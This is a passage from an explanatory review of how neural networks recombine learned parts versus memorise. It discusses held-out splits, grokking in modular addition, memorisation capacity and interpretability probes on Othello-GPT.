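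The researchers withheld between an eighth and more than 99% of the tasks, and varied the number of modules, the size of the network and the form of the task description. A plain feedforward network, with no attention, could handle the withheld tasks if it had trained on enough others. The number of training tasks it needed grew more slowly than the total number of tasks. Whether the description was a sentence, a set of examples or a scrambled code mattered little, as long as it identified the task and the network was large enough.

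Larger networks did better on withheld tasks, although they also have more room to memorise. As an explanation, Redhardt and colleagues offer a proof that a network can approximate every task in such a family with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of modules, whereas memorising every task takes capacity that grows exponentially. As the family grows, the general solution comes to need far less capacity than memorising. The proof shows that this solution exists, but Redhardt and colleagues leave open whether training will find it.

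Coverage of the combinations mattered as much as their number. Every module has to appear in training, which is obvious. The training combinations must also be connected, meaning that no group of modules may appear only with its own members. Simple addition shows why. Suppose that each colour and each shape has a hidden number, the task is to give the total, and the training data contain only two combinations:

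green + triangle = 5

red + square = 4

The hidden numbers might be green 2, triangle 3, red 1 and square 3, in which case a green square is 5. They might also be green 3, triangle 2, red 1 and square 3, in which case a green square is 6. Both sets of numbers fit the training data perfectly, so no learner could know the answer. One more training example, such as a red triangle, would connect the two groups and determine the answer.

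Having a few rare modules noticeably lowered accuracy, but having a few very common ones did not. Redhardt and colleagues suggest that a network can easily memorise the few tasks in which a rare module appears, so learning the module itself brings little benefit.

"Scaling" in this study's title mostly means adding more different combinations, so its findings are consistent with the study of coloured shapes by Uselis and colleagues. They found that a greater diversity of combinations improved recombination, but more data alone did not.

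A held-out test can also be more or less strict about what it withholds. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* introduces an index, c, for the number of relevant attributes that every test picture is sure to share with its nearest training picture. With size, colour and shape as the attributes, c has four possible values:

| c | Missing from training, for example |
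|---|---|
| 0 | everything blue |
| 1 | every blue cube, every small cube and every small blue object |
| 2 | small blue cubes only |
| 3 | nothing |

The evaluation covers more than 5,000 training runs of image models on six datasets. The amount of training data and the number of training combinations stayed fixed as c changed. At c = 0 every model failed, and at c = 3 (or its equivalent for datasets with more attributes) almost every model had perfect accuracy. In between, accuracy mostly rose with c. On two of the datasets, most models scored close to 100% when only larger combinations were missing from training, but struggled when pairs were missing too.

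Models can pass the easier test without separating all the attributes. A model that treats "small cube" as a single unit can still recognise a small blue cube if it was trained on small cubes in other colours. It is recombining parts, but they are bigger than the experimenter assumed. Earlier studies used different values of c, often without reporting it, which probably explains some of their disagreements.

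Training up to 240 times longer did not change the results, although it would have allowed time for grokking, a late switch from memorising to generalising. Giving each attribute its own first layer and sharing the rest of the network raised average accuracy by about 23 points over a standard network. On CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes, accuracy rose from 24.7% to 54.3%, so the network still got almost half the test images wrong, even though every attribute value in them was familiar. This design also requires the attributes to be specified in advance, so the improvement does not show that a network can discover them.

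### New sequence, old function

In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (November 2026) identified a way even a careful train-test split can mislead. They trained small transformers to apply some sequences of functions to strings of letters, then tested them on other sequences. One function sorts the letters, another keeps only the vowels, and a third returns the most frequent letter. "Direct" models learned to give only the final output, while "step-by-step" models also learned to write the result after each function.

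Different sequences of functions can have the same effect, which Pruthi and colleagues call composition equivalence. For example, keeping the vowels of "banana" gives "aaa", whose most frequent letter is "a". In the opposite order, the most frequent letter of "banana" is "a", and keeping the vowels leaves "a". The two orders agree whenever the word's most frequent letter is a vowel, but they disagree for "pepper", where the first gives "e" and the second gives nothing. A network that has learned one order as a single operation can therefore often answer correctly for the other without using the separate functions.

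They removed the overlap in two ways. For the string functions, they grouped sequences that gave the same output on at least 1% of 1,000 random inputs, and kept each group entirely in training or in the test. Direct models' accuracy on sequences of six functions fell to nearly zero. It rose to roughly 80% as they let more test sequences have an equivalent in training. The low 1% threshold makes the groups broad, and the sequences in some groups share the same last few functions, so part of the drop may come from unfamiliar endings.

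The other method avoids that problem because each function was a random substitution table for letters, so two sequences almost never amount to the same function. On a random 80/20 split, direct models got 0% of the withheld sequences right, even with only two functions per sequence, although they had learned to apply the training sequences perfectly, even to new strings. Adding a do-nothing function at varying positions in the sequence made performance nearly perfect, because each withheld sequence now had equivalents in training.

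Step-by-step models were nearly perfect on random splits with either set of functions. Their weakness was module coverage, that is, whether each function appears in the same positions and next to the same neighbours in training and test. Pruthi and colleagues measure a mismatch in position with a standard formula for comparing probabilities, averaged over positions:

D = Σ p_test × ln(p_test / p_train)

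If "sort" comes first in 90% of training sequences and "filter" in the other 10%, and the test reverses these proportions, then for the first position

D = 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 1.76

D would be 0 if the proportions were equal, and infinite if a function came first in the test but never in training. Accuracy fell steadily for both kinds of model as the mismatch grew. Many models had evidently learned to sort mainly when sorting came first, rather than at any position.

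These results seem to conflict with those of Redhardt and colleagues, whose networks handled combinations withheld from training without writing down any steps. The most likely reason is that the tasks differ. Redhardt's modules are added together, whereas in a sequence each function works on the output of the one before, so a model that answers directly has to produce the intermediate result internally. Research on two-hop questions tests whether language models can do that with facts.

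Pruthi and colleagues argue that a combination should count as "unseen" only if it produces a new overall function, and that many positive results for direct models may be artefacts of tests that ignored this. The argument is strong for sequences of functions but harder to apply to sentences or pictures, where the equivalent of an overall function is less clear.

### When the training data are most of the web

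All these experiments depend on knowing what was in the training data. Outsiders mostly do not know this for large language models, and even the developers could hardly check trillions of words for every paraphrase. A model that correctly answers a supposedly new question may be recalling a forum post. This uncertainty weakens the evidence from successes more than from failures, because a model that fails on a combination evidently did not benefit from any earlier exposure to it.

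Researchers can remove the doubt completely by training a network from scratch on data they generated themselves, as in SCAN and the work of Redhardt and colleagues. But these networks are small, and what holds for a three-layer transformer may not hold for a model trained on the web. Pruthi and colleagues got similar results from a 12-layer version, and found the same effect of equivalence when they further trained Gemma 3 1B, a language model with a billion weights.

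Invented words are an easier control and work with models of any size. In Lake and Baroni's episodes, the meaning of "dax" exists only in the examples supplied with the question, so no web page can contain the answer. Invented words can therefore show that an answer is new, but the model may still have been trained on many puzzles of the same form.

Researchers can also vary the training data directly. Pruthi and colleagues further trained Llama 3 8B to predict the output of short programs from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, and varied whether the training set included other programs that did the same job as the test programs. Accuracy rose substantially when these equivalents were included but barely improved otherwise. The pattern persisted when they replaced the function names with random strings, so the model was not simply associating names with outputs. They also tested the model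 before this training to check what it could already do. The comparison still assumes that the model's original training had not covered the task, and real programs differ in many ways that the researchers could not control.

### A proof that nobody had written

The cleanest way to rule out a remembered answer is to pose a problem that nobody has solved. The best current models can help solve some of these. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. This function encodes the prime numbers. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026), there was a four-page note but no conventional paper. The proof was 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in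 which a computer can check every step.

A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several separately written programs had checked the logic. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a further check found the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms.

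There was no earlier proof to remember, so this one cannot have come from a lookup table of whole answers. But it does use published results, which Rubinstein has compiled in a census, and drawing on established theorems to reach a new conclusion fits the definition of recombination well. Anthropic described an earlier result by Claude on the same function in similar terms, as extending the reach of mathematicians' ideas. It is hard to judge so far how much the individual steps depart from known arguments, because Rubinstein's human-readable account was still a working draft two days after the release and took many of its inputs from the Lean code without proving them.

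As a test of recombination, the proof also lacks SCAN's set of withheld problems, so it gives no success rate, and nobody can vary the training data to find out which theorems Claude needed to have seen. The proof shows that such a system can reach a correct result far outside its training data, but it gives little evidence of how reliably the system does so or, because a mathematician took part, of what the model contributed alone.

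A correct Lean proof is weak evidence about the form of the knowledge inside the model that wrote it. The proof consists of explicit symbols and rules, but the model may not contain anything similar. It could write each step by resemblance to steps in other proofs. Lean rejects invalid steps, so a system that makes many attempts and keeps those that pass could produce a valid proof even if its grasp of the rules were patchy. Writing out the steps also reduces how much the model has to do internally. Pruthi's models could not apply two substitution tables in a new order when they had to answer immediately, but managed easily when they could write down the intermediate result. In a long proof, the model can reread the intermediate results it has written, so it may never need to hold many of them together internally.

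Correct written steps would not settle the question either. When Pruthi's step-by-step models could exploit equivalent sequences, they sometimes gave the right final answer after wrong intermediate ones. The steps a model writes therefore need not be the ones that produce its answer. The two speakers in Evans's example pose the same problem on a small scale. Evans thought that examining their internal states could in principle tell them apart, but in practice he had to rely on further behaviour. By contrast, anyone who has an artificial network's weights can record every activation.

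## How does structured knowledge differ from memorisation inside a network?

Researchers have found both memorised solutions and general methods in the weights of a few small networks. They have also tracked the change as a general method replaced a memorised solution.

### Perfect scores on meaningless answers

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained image networks on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, after replacing every label with a random one. One network, Inception, still reached 100% accuracy on the training pictures, but it scored 9.78% on new pictures, about what guessing would give. When trained on the true labels with the same settings, it again reached 100% on the training pictures, but scored 85.75% on new ones.

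A perfect training score is therefore no evidence of structure. The result also extended to a much larger dataset, ImageNet, which has over a million training pictures in 1,000 categories. A larger network fitted 95.2% of the random labels there. Networks also fitted labels attached to pure noise.

When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks fitted all of them, right and wrong, and still classified new pictures better than chance. Their accuracy on new pictures fell steadily as the share of wrong labels grew. A single network can evidently both learn a general pattern and memorise exceptions to it.

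These results undermined a standard explanation of learning, that a model too simple to memorise its data has to find the pattern in it. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), a philosophical discussion of the experiment, points out that these networks are able to memorise their data and still generalise well. So we can't tell whether a network has memorised its data just from knowing that it could.

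Even a network trained on random labels can do more than memorise them. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that such training can help a network learn a later task on new pictures, although it can also hurt if the later layers become too specialised. Where it helps, the network must have learned something about pictures in general.

### Addition on a circle

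The best-understood case of a network that first memorises and then generalises comes from Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, where the count restarts from 0 on reaching 113, so 55 + 71 gives 13 instead of 126. The training set contained 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, or about 3,830. Each number occurred in dozens of training pairs, so a withheld pair was a new combination of familiar numbers.

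Training accuracy quickly reached 100%, while accuracy on the withheld pairs stayed low. It rose to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. This delayed jump is an example of grokking.

Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights how the final network adds. It treats numbers as positions on a circle, much as a clock does, and adds them by adding their angles. The first layer turns each number into the cosine and sine of an angle:

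a → cos(wa), sin(wa), with w = 2πk/113

Here k is a whole number that sets how many times the numbers 0 to 112 wrap around the circle. The attention and feedforward components then combine the two inputs by means of two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, the network gives every candidate answer c a score:

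cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The score is highest when c is the correct answer, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns, and its cosine is 1.

An ordinary clock is small enough to do by hand. It has 12 numbers, spaced 30° apart. To add 3 hours to 10 o'clock, we need the angles 300° and 90°. Their cosines are 0.5 and 0, and their sines are −0.87 and 1. The identities give

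cosine of the total = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

sine of the total = (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

These are the cosine and sine of 30°, the position of 1 o'clock. The scores for some candidate answers are:

| candidate | calculation | score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 × 0.87 + 0.5 × 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.87 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.87 × (−0.5) + 0.5 × 0.87 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.87 × (−0.87) + 0.5 × (−0.5) | −1 |

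The correct answer scores highest, but 2 o'clock comes close. With 113 numbers on one circle, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998, and a little noise could make one of them score higher. The network avoids this by adding up the scores from five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5. An answer that is off by one scores about −2, because consecutive numbers sit far apart on most of these circles.

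Several checks support this account. The formula for the scores explains 95% of the variation in the network's actual outputs. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the outputs, the loss, a measure of how far the outputs are from the right answers, became much higher. Removing everything except the five frequencies reduced the loss by 70%, so the discarded parts had, on balance, been making the outputs worse.

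This is structured knowledge in a strict sense, because the network represents 55 the same way whatever number it is adding to it, and uses the same procedure for every pair. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the change as a "transition from rote memorization to principled understanding". "Principled" seems fair, but "understanding" is more of a stretch for a circuit (a part of a network that carries out one job) that can add only in this one system of numbers.

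### How the general method takes over

The circuit behind the jump in test accuracy forms gradually, even though the jump looks sudden. Nanda and colleagues knew which five frequencies the finished network used, so they could go back to earlier stages of training and measure how well the network did with only those frequencies and how badly it did on its training pairs without them.

Up to about epoch 1,400, the network fitted the training pairs by memorising them, without relying on the five frequencies. The circuit formed between then and about epoch 9,400. Over that period, removing the frequencies hurt training performance more and more, while the frequencies alone gave better and better answers. Test performance hardly changed, presumably because the memorised material still disturbed the scores on new pairs. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, the network lost that material and test accuracy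 rose sharply. Nanda and colleagues call this last phase clean-up.

The network already had a perfect score on its training pairs, so it isn't obvious why training should have changed anything. The explanation lies in weight decay, a common technique that steadily shrinks the weights during training. Its effect is roughly that training minimises

L + λ Σ wᵢ²

where L is the loss on the training data, the wᵢ are the weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Once L is close to zero, the main way to reduce the total is to get the same answers with smaller weights. Memorising takes some extra weight for every pair, whereas a circuit that adds can handle all the pairs at no extra cost. If there are enough training pairs, the circuit is cheaper.

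*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of interpretability research, describes how Vikrant Varma and colleagues tested this explanation in 2023. If training favours the more efficient solution, a network that has already learned to generalise should go back to memorising when it is trained further on a much smaller dataset, because there is less to memorise. Near the dataset size at which the two solutions are equally efficient, a network should generalise late and only partly. Experiments confirmed both predictions. This is better evidence than an explanation fitted to the original curves, since nobody had observed either effect before.

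In Nanda's experiments, the networks never generalised on this task without weight decay or some other restraint on the weights. But weight decay can't be the general reason why networks generalise, because Zhang's Inception network scored 85.75% on new pictures without it and 86.03% with it.

The memorised and general solutions may also overlap. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied two-layer networks without attention that added modulo 23. Each neuron started with a random mixture of frequencies. The frequency that started out strongest and best aligned between the layers grew fastest and eventually dominated the neuron. This was already under way while the network was memorising, so He and colleagues describe the memorised solution as a noisy version of the general one, which weight decay then cleaned up. Nanda's transformer, by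 contrast, made no use of its final frequencies early in training. The two set-ups differ in size, design and the share of the data used for training, so both descriptions may be right.

He and colleagues also found that the memorising network answered some withheld pairs correctly, those whose mirror image was in the training set. A network that has memorised 3 + 5 may get 5 + 3 right without being able to add anything else. Pruthi's models could similarly exploit equivalent sequences.

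The finished network in effect adds up its neurons' support for each possible answer. For 3 + 5, the idealised version of He's network supports 8 most strongly, but it also gives about half as much extra support to 6 and 10, the doubles of the two inputs. We would not expect a table of memorised sums to favour the doubles.

It is less clear why training produces waves. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that much of the existing theory treats the weights as waves from the outset, and so assumes part of what it should explain. Waves can represent this kind of addition, but that doesn't mean training has to produce them.

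### More than one way to add

Networks do not always learn the same algorithm, even for this simple task. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59. Some used the method that Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. A transformer whose attention proportions they had fixed in advance used a different method, the Pizza.

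The Pizza algorithm also places the numbers on a circle, but it then takes the midpoint between the two inputs. On a 12-hour clock, 10 and 3 add up to 1 o'clock, as do 12 and 1, and 7 and 6. The midpoints of all these pairs lie on one line through the centre. The network can therefore work out the answer from the line, or slice, on which the midpoint falls. The scores of the two algorithms differ by a single factor:

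Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor makes the Pizza less reliable when the inputs are far apart on the circle. For 1 and 7, which are opposite each other, the factor is |cos(−90°)| = 0, so every candidate answer scores zero. Their midpoint is the centre of the clock, which is also the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the two pairs have different sums. Real networks compensate by using several circles, on which different pairs are opposite. A Pizza network got 32.8% of its answers right with one circle left intact and 91.4% with three. On a single circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in that network's outputs, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

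Small changes to a network's width or to the strength of its attention could switch it from one algorithm to the other, and some networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza at once. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that these are variants of a single more abstract algorithm. They compare it to an old theorem about remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and of 10 when divided by 13, though several numbers meet each condition alone. In the trained networks, each frequency similarly gives rough, partial information about the answer, and McCracken and colleagues found that the number of frequencies grew only with the logarithm of the modulus.

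Whether the Clock and the Pizza count as one algorithm or two depends on how much detail the description includes. Both use the same code for a given number in every sum, so both are structured. Looking for one particular mechanism can therefore miss structured knowledge. A researcher who searched a Pizza network for the Clock might wrongly conclude that the network had memorised its answers.

### How much a language model can memorise

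Nobody has reverse-engineered a large language model as completely as these small networks, but researchers can still measure how much such a model can memorise. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on random strings. These strings contain no pattern to learn, so any improvement in predicting them must come from memorisation.

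Memorisation can be measured in bits. In one experiment, each string had 64 tokens, drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Identifying one token takes log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, so a whole string holds 704 bits. If a trained model gives the right token a probability of one half, identifying that token takes only 1 more bit, so the model must have stored the other 10. Adding up the stored bits across the dataset gives the total that the model has memorised.

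As the datasets grew, the total stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (a number set during training). A model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 strings. Doubling the precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits raised the average per parameter only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the extra precision was not available for storage.

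The figure depends on what a model stores and how it is trained. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares it with Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li's earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter for invented facts. Morris and colleagues note that their figure is a lower bound, because training may not find the most efficient way to store data.

If the measured capacity per parameter holds for large models, a model with 8 billion parameters can store about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size whose training text takes up around 7 terabytes, roughly two thousand times as much. The capacity was measured in models with at most about 20 million parameters, so this is a long extrapolation. But the gap is so wide that even if the estimate is far off, the model can't have memorised more than a small part of its training text word for word.

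For real text, Morris and colleagues had to separate memorisation from general knowledge of the language. A model that completes "2¹⁰⁰ =" correctly may have stored the answer or calculated it. They therefore counted information as memorised only if a reference model trained on much more text could not also supply it. With small datasets, models mostly memorised. Performance on new text began to improve once the data exceeded the model's capacity. The researchers suggest that a model with no room left has to share information between examples. With very large datasets, models completed training passages no more often than passages they had never seen. Exact recitation of training text is therefore not always a sign of memorisation, because some text is predictable.

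A lack of room to memorise can't fully explain why networks generalise. The answers to Nanda's training pairs come to only about 26,000 bits, and the transformer had over 200,000 weights. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) studied small transformers that learned division modulo a prime number. Some generalised straight away even though they had ample capacity to memorise the training set.

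Speed mattered more. Song and Ye timed how long each model took to generalise and to memorise an equivalent set of random answers. Memorising was slow when the data filled a large share of the model's capacity. Their fitted formula gives about 37 epochs when the data would fill a tenth of that capacity, and about 3,100 when they would fill half. Smaller models therefore learned to divide before they could have memorised the answers. Larger ones memorised first and generalised later, and this delay first appeared at roughly the model size where the two times were equal. According to the formulas, no size of model would show the delay consistently for primes above about 168, and none of the models tested with 197 and 199 did. Because the times come from separate runs, they do not show how the two processes interfere within one network.

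### Separating recitation from reasoning

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to find and remove the weights responsible for memorisation. Their method uses curvature, which indicates how sharply the loss rises when the weights change slightly in a particular direction.

For a single memorised example, some directions are very sharply curved, since a slight change to the weights can destroy the memory. Averaged over many examples, however, directions that serve only a few inputs look almost flat compared with those that many inputs share. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 1 for each of 1,000 inputs, while another has a curvature of 50 for one memorised input and 0 for the rest. Their averages are 1 and 0.05. Merullo and colleagues kept the directions with high average curvature and deleted the flat ones.

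They first tried this on an image transformer trained with 10% of its labels randomised, much as in Zhang's experiment. Before the edit, the network gave the memorised label for 81.6% of the mislabelled pictures and the true one for 10.5%. Afterwards it gave the memorised label for 3.5% and the true one for 66.5%. Accuracy on new pictures rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. Evidently the network already contained the information needed to label many of the mislabelled pictures correctly, but the memorised labels had overridden it.

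The main test used OLMo-2 7B, a language model whose training data is public, so Merullo and colleagues could collect passages that the model could recite. They edited the feedforward weights in three of its 32 layers. Given the first 64 tokens of a memorised passage, the original model reproduced the next 48 exactly in 99.9% of cases, and the edited model in 3.4%. For famous quotations, which were not used to tune the edit, the rate fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

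Other abilities suffered to very different degrees:

| task | share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| factual questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| mathematics | 66–74% |
| reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original and correctly calculated 80 and 160, but it then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260.

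Rare facts were more fragile than common ones. Accuracy on countries' largest cities changed by a few percentage points, but accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78%. A fact that appears often in many contexts may become part of the widely shared directions, while a rare one may depend on weights used for little else.

Merullo and colleagues leave open the possibility that the model hasn't memorised its arithmetic but relies on precise machinery that it uses for nothing else. The modular addition circuit is as structured as anything found in a network, yet a circuit like it inside a language model would be unused on nearly all text. Its average curvature would therefore be low, and the edit might delete it. The method separates widely used weights from narrowly used ones, which only partly matches the distinction between structure and memorisation.

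These weights can also be found without using curvature. In the language model, a simpler edit that removed only the weakest components of the weight matrices reduced recitation about as much, to 3.0% for the training passages and 17.5% for the quotations. Curvature had a clearer advantage in the image model.

### Layers that specialise

If some weights mainly serve recitation, recombination might also depend on particular parts of the network. Liu (2025), in *Layer Specialization Underlying Compositional Reasoning in Transformers*, looked for such parts in transformers with up to six layers. The training data came from an artificial grammar that starts with one symbol and repeatedly expands each symbol into several others, so every sequence has a tree-like structure. Liu tested the models on training sequences, new sequences of the same kind, new combinations of known rules, and sequences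 in which the symbols occurred with different frequencies.

Liu calculated how much each layer's attention varied with the position of tokens in the tree. A high score means the layer treats tokens differently according to their structural role. In models that read from left to right, the first layer scored 0.24 on new combinations of rules and 0.51 on sequences with changed frequencies. The second layer showed the opposite pattern, scoring 0.49 and 0.11. In models that read in both directions, the last layer scored highest on both tests, at 0.52 and 0.51.

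The average score rose steeply while the models were memorising, levelled off as they began to handle new sequences of the same kind, and changed only slightly when they started to succeed with new combinations. In the left-to-right models, it fell a little during this last stage, which Liu interprets as specialisation becoming concentrated in fewer layers.

This is weaker evidence than the work on modular addition. The scores describe patterns of attention, not accuracy, so two models with equal scores may not perform equally well. Most of the increase also came during memorisation, so a specialised layer doesn't reliably indicate a general method. Liu acknowledges that the link with performance is a correlation, and that only interventions could show whether the specialised layers cause the performance.

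### Why a structured system still has to store things

The network that learned to add modulo 113 still stores a separate vector for each of the 113 numbers after it generalises. Trigonometry cannot determine which token stands for 55, so the network has to store the position of 55 on each of its circles and look it up every time. In this sense the general solution also contains a lookup table, but one with 113 entries instead of 12,769, and its entries are parts of problems instead of whole answers.

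Most factual knowledge needs far more storage than this. No rule lets a model work out the capital of France from the capitals of other countries, so it has to store each one. But a stored fact isn't necessarily memorised in the narrow sense of an answer that fails to carry over to new cases. Merullo and colleagues place facts between recitation and reasoning because a fact like "Paris is the capital of France" is a specific piece of information that a model can still use in sentences it has never seen.

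Their edit also gives some idea of how the two kinds of knowledge work together, because it removed some of the model's facts but left most of its ability to use facts it was given. The edited model lost between 14% and 26% of its accuracy on factual questions when it had to answer from memory, but at most 7% when the relevant text came with the question.

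## How do researchers look for structure, and what does each method prove?

Researchers could explain the modular addition network almost completely because it was tiny and did only one thing. For larger networks, they rely on methods that each give a partial explanation. They can read information out of the activations, split the activations into parts, change them, or replace them with a simpler description. The evidence gets stronger in that order. Researchers have tried all of these methods on Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The moves determine the true board position, so researchers can check what each method finds.

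### A network trained on lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was just a list of squares, such as E3, and the network had to predict the next square. The data included no description of the board, the colours or the rules, and no information that C4 lies next to B4.

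On games absent from training, the network's top-ranked move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To test whether it had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate was still 0.02%. The network had evidently not stored whole lists of moves. It might have kept track of the board or learned some simpler way to guess legal squares.

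### Probes

A linear probe for one square takes the 512 activations at the latest move and computes

p = softmax(Wx)

Here x is the list of activations, and W is a table of learned numbers that converts x into a score for each possible state of the square. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The researcher keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts only W until p matches the true state of the square in many positions. The researcher then tests the probe on positions that were not used to train it.

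Li and colleagues first trained linear probes to tell whether each square on the board was black, white or empty. These probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, only slightly better than probes on an untrained network. Probes with an extra layer had an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 26% on the untrained network. The trained network seemed to represent the board, but in a form too complicated for linear probes to read accurately.

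In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg showed that the representation was linear after all. When they labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent, linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy.

Suppose the activations contain a number m, which is 1 if a disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and a number t, which is 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. The disc is black exactly when m × t = 1. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of m and t, which cannot give their product, so it cannot identify black discs even though the activations contain the necessary information. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that information is missing, because the researcher may have tested for the wrong variable, such as "black" instead of "mine".

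A successful probe can mislead in the opposite way. If the activations contain only a record of the moves, a powerful probe could learn to work out the board from that record, even though the network might not have learned to do so. The untrained network is a useful check because its activations also preserve some information about the moves, and the same kind of probe did badly on them.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a more general check in 2019, which they called a control task. For a probe that identifies parts of speech, the control gives every word in the vocabulary a random label. There is no pattern to find, so the probe can succeed only by memorising the labels. The measure of interest is

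selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose two probes both identify parts of speech 97% of the time, but one also gets 93% of the random labels right and the other only 71%. Their selectivities are 4 and 26 points. The second probe's success is stronger evidence about the network, because that probe is worse at memorising. Researchers never agreed on how complex a probe should be. According to *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025), researchers went on to propose several other ways to weigh a probe's accuracy against its complexity.

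The Othello result seems to extend beyond one small model. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) retested it on seven families of language models, including LLaMA-2 and Mistral, and argues that they too form a model of the board.

Even a highly selective probe shows only that the information is present. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, trained linear probes that accurately separated legal from illegal moves, but left open whether pushing the activations along the probes' directions would change the network's play. They also cite a warning from Keyon Vafa and colleagues, who found that a version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games predicted a move after one opening but not after another, although both openings led to the same board.

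### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only what a researcher has thought of looking for. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a small network that learns a long list of directions, d₁, d₂ and so on, and approximates each vector of activations x as a weighted sum of a few of them. Its training minimises

‖x − (b + Σ fᵢ dᵢ)‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

The first term measures how badly the sum reconstructs x, with b as a constant offset. The second grows with the weights fᵢ, which discourages the autoencoder from using many directions at once. λ sets the balance between the two terms. Some newer designs limit the number of active directions in other ways. A feature is one of these directions, and fᵢ is its strength on a particular input. There are more features than entries in x, and researchers hope that each feature will correspond to one concept, which they can identify from the inputs on which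 the feature is strongest. Other tools use different selection criteria. The Jacobian lens, for example, looks for activations that the model is poised to put into words.

In early work on Othello-GPT, sparse autoencoders found only 9 of 180 board features, according to a 2024 report by Robert Huben and colleagues, cited by Cao and colleagues. Linear probes can read nearly the whole board, so a sparse autoencoder's failure to find a feature is weak evidence that the network lacks it.

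The choice of autoencoder matters too. Cao and colleagues tried to detect illegal moves from the size of the jump in the activations from one move to the next. Given one illegal and one legal move, a score based on the raw activations ranked the illegal one as more suspicious about 68% of the time. The best of eight types of autoencoder raised this to about 75%, but only some of the eight did better than the raw activations. A clear feature found by an autoencoder is evidence of a recurring pattern in the activations, but it takes a separate test to show whether the network uses that pattern.

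Even a complete list of features would not show whether the features share parts. An ideal autoencoder for Othello might find 192 features, one for each of the 64 squares in each of three states. "C4 mine", "C4 yours" and "D6 mine" would be three separate entries, whether or not the first two share a code for C4 and the first and third share a code for "mine". If the features share nothing, the network has something closer to a table of pairs than to structured knowledge, as with the old units for "John-subject" and "John-object".

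In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) looked for shared parts with a probe based on Smolensky's tensor products. The probe has one vector for each square and one for each state, and it binds square vectors to state vectors. With 52 numbers in each square vector and 2 in each state vector, it identified the state of the board's squares with 99% accuracy, using 57.5% as many parameters as 192 separate directions would need.

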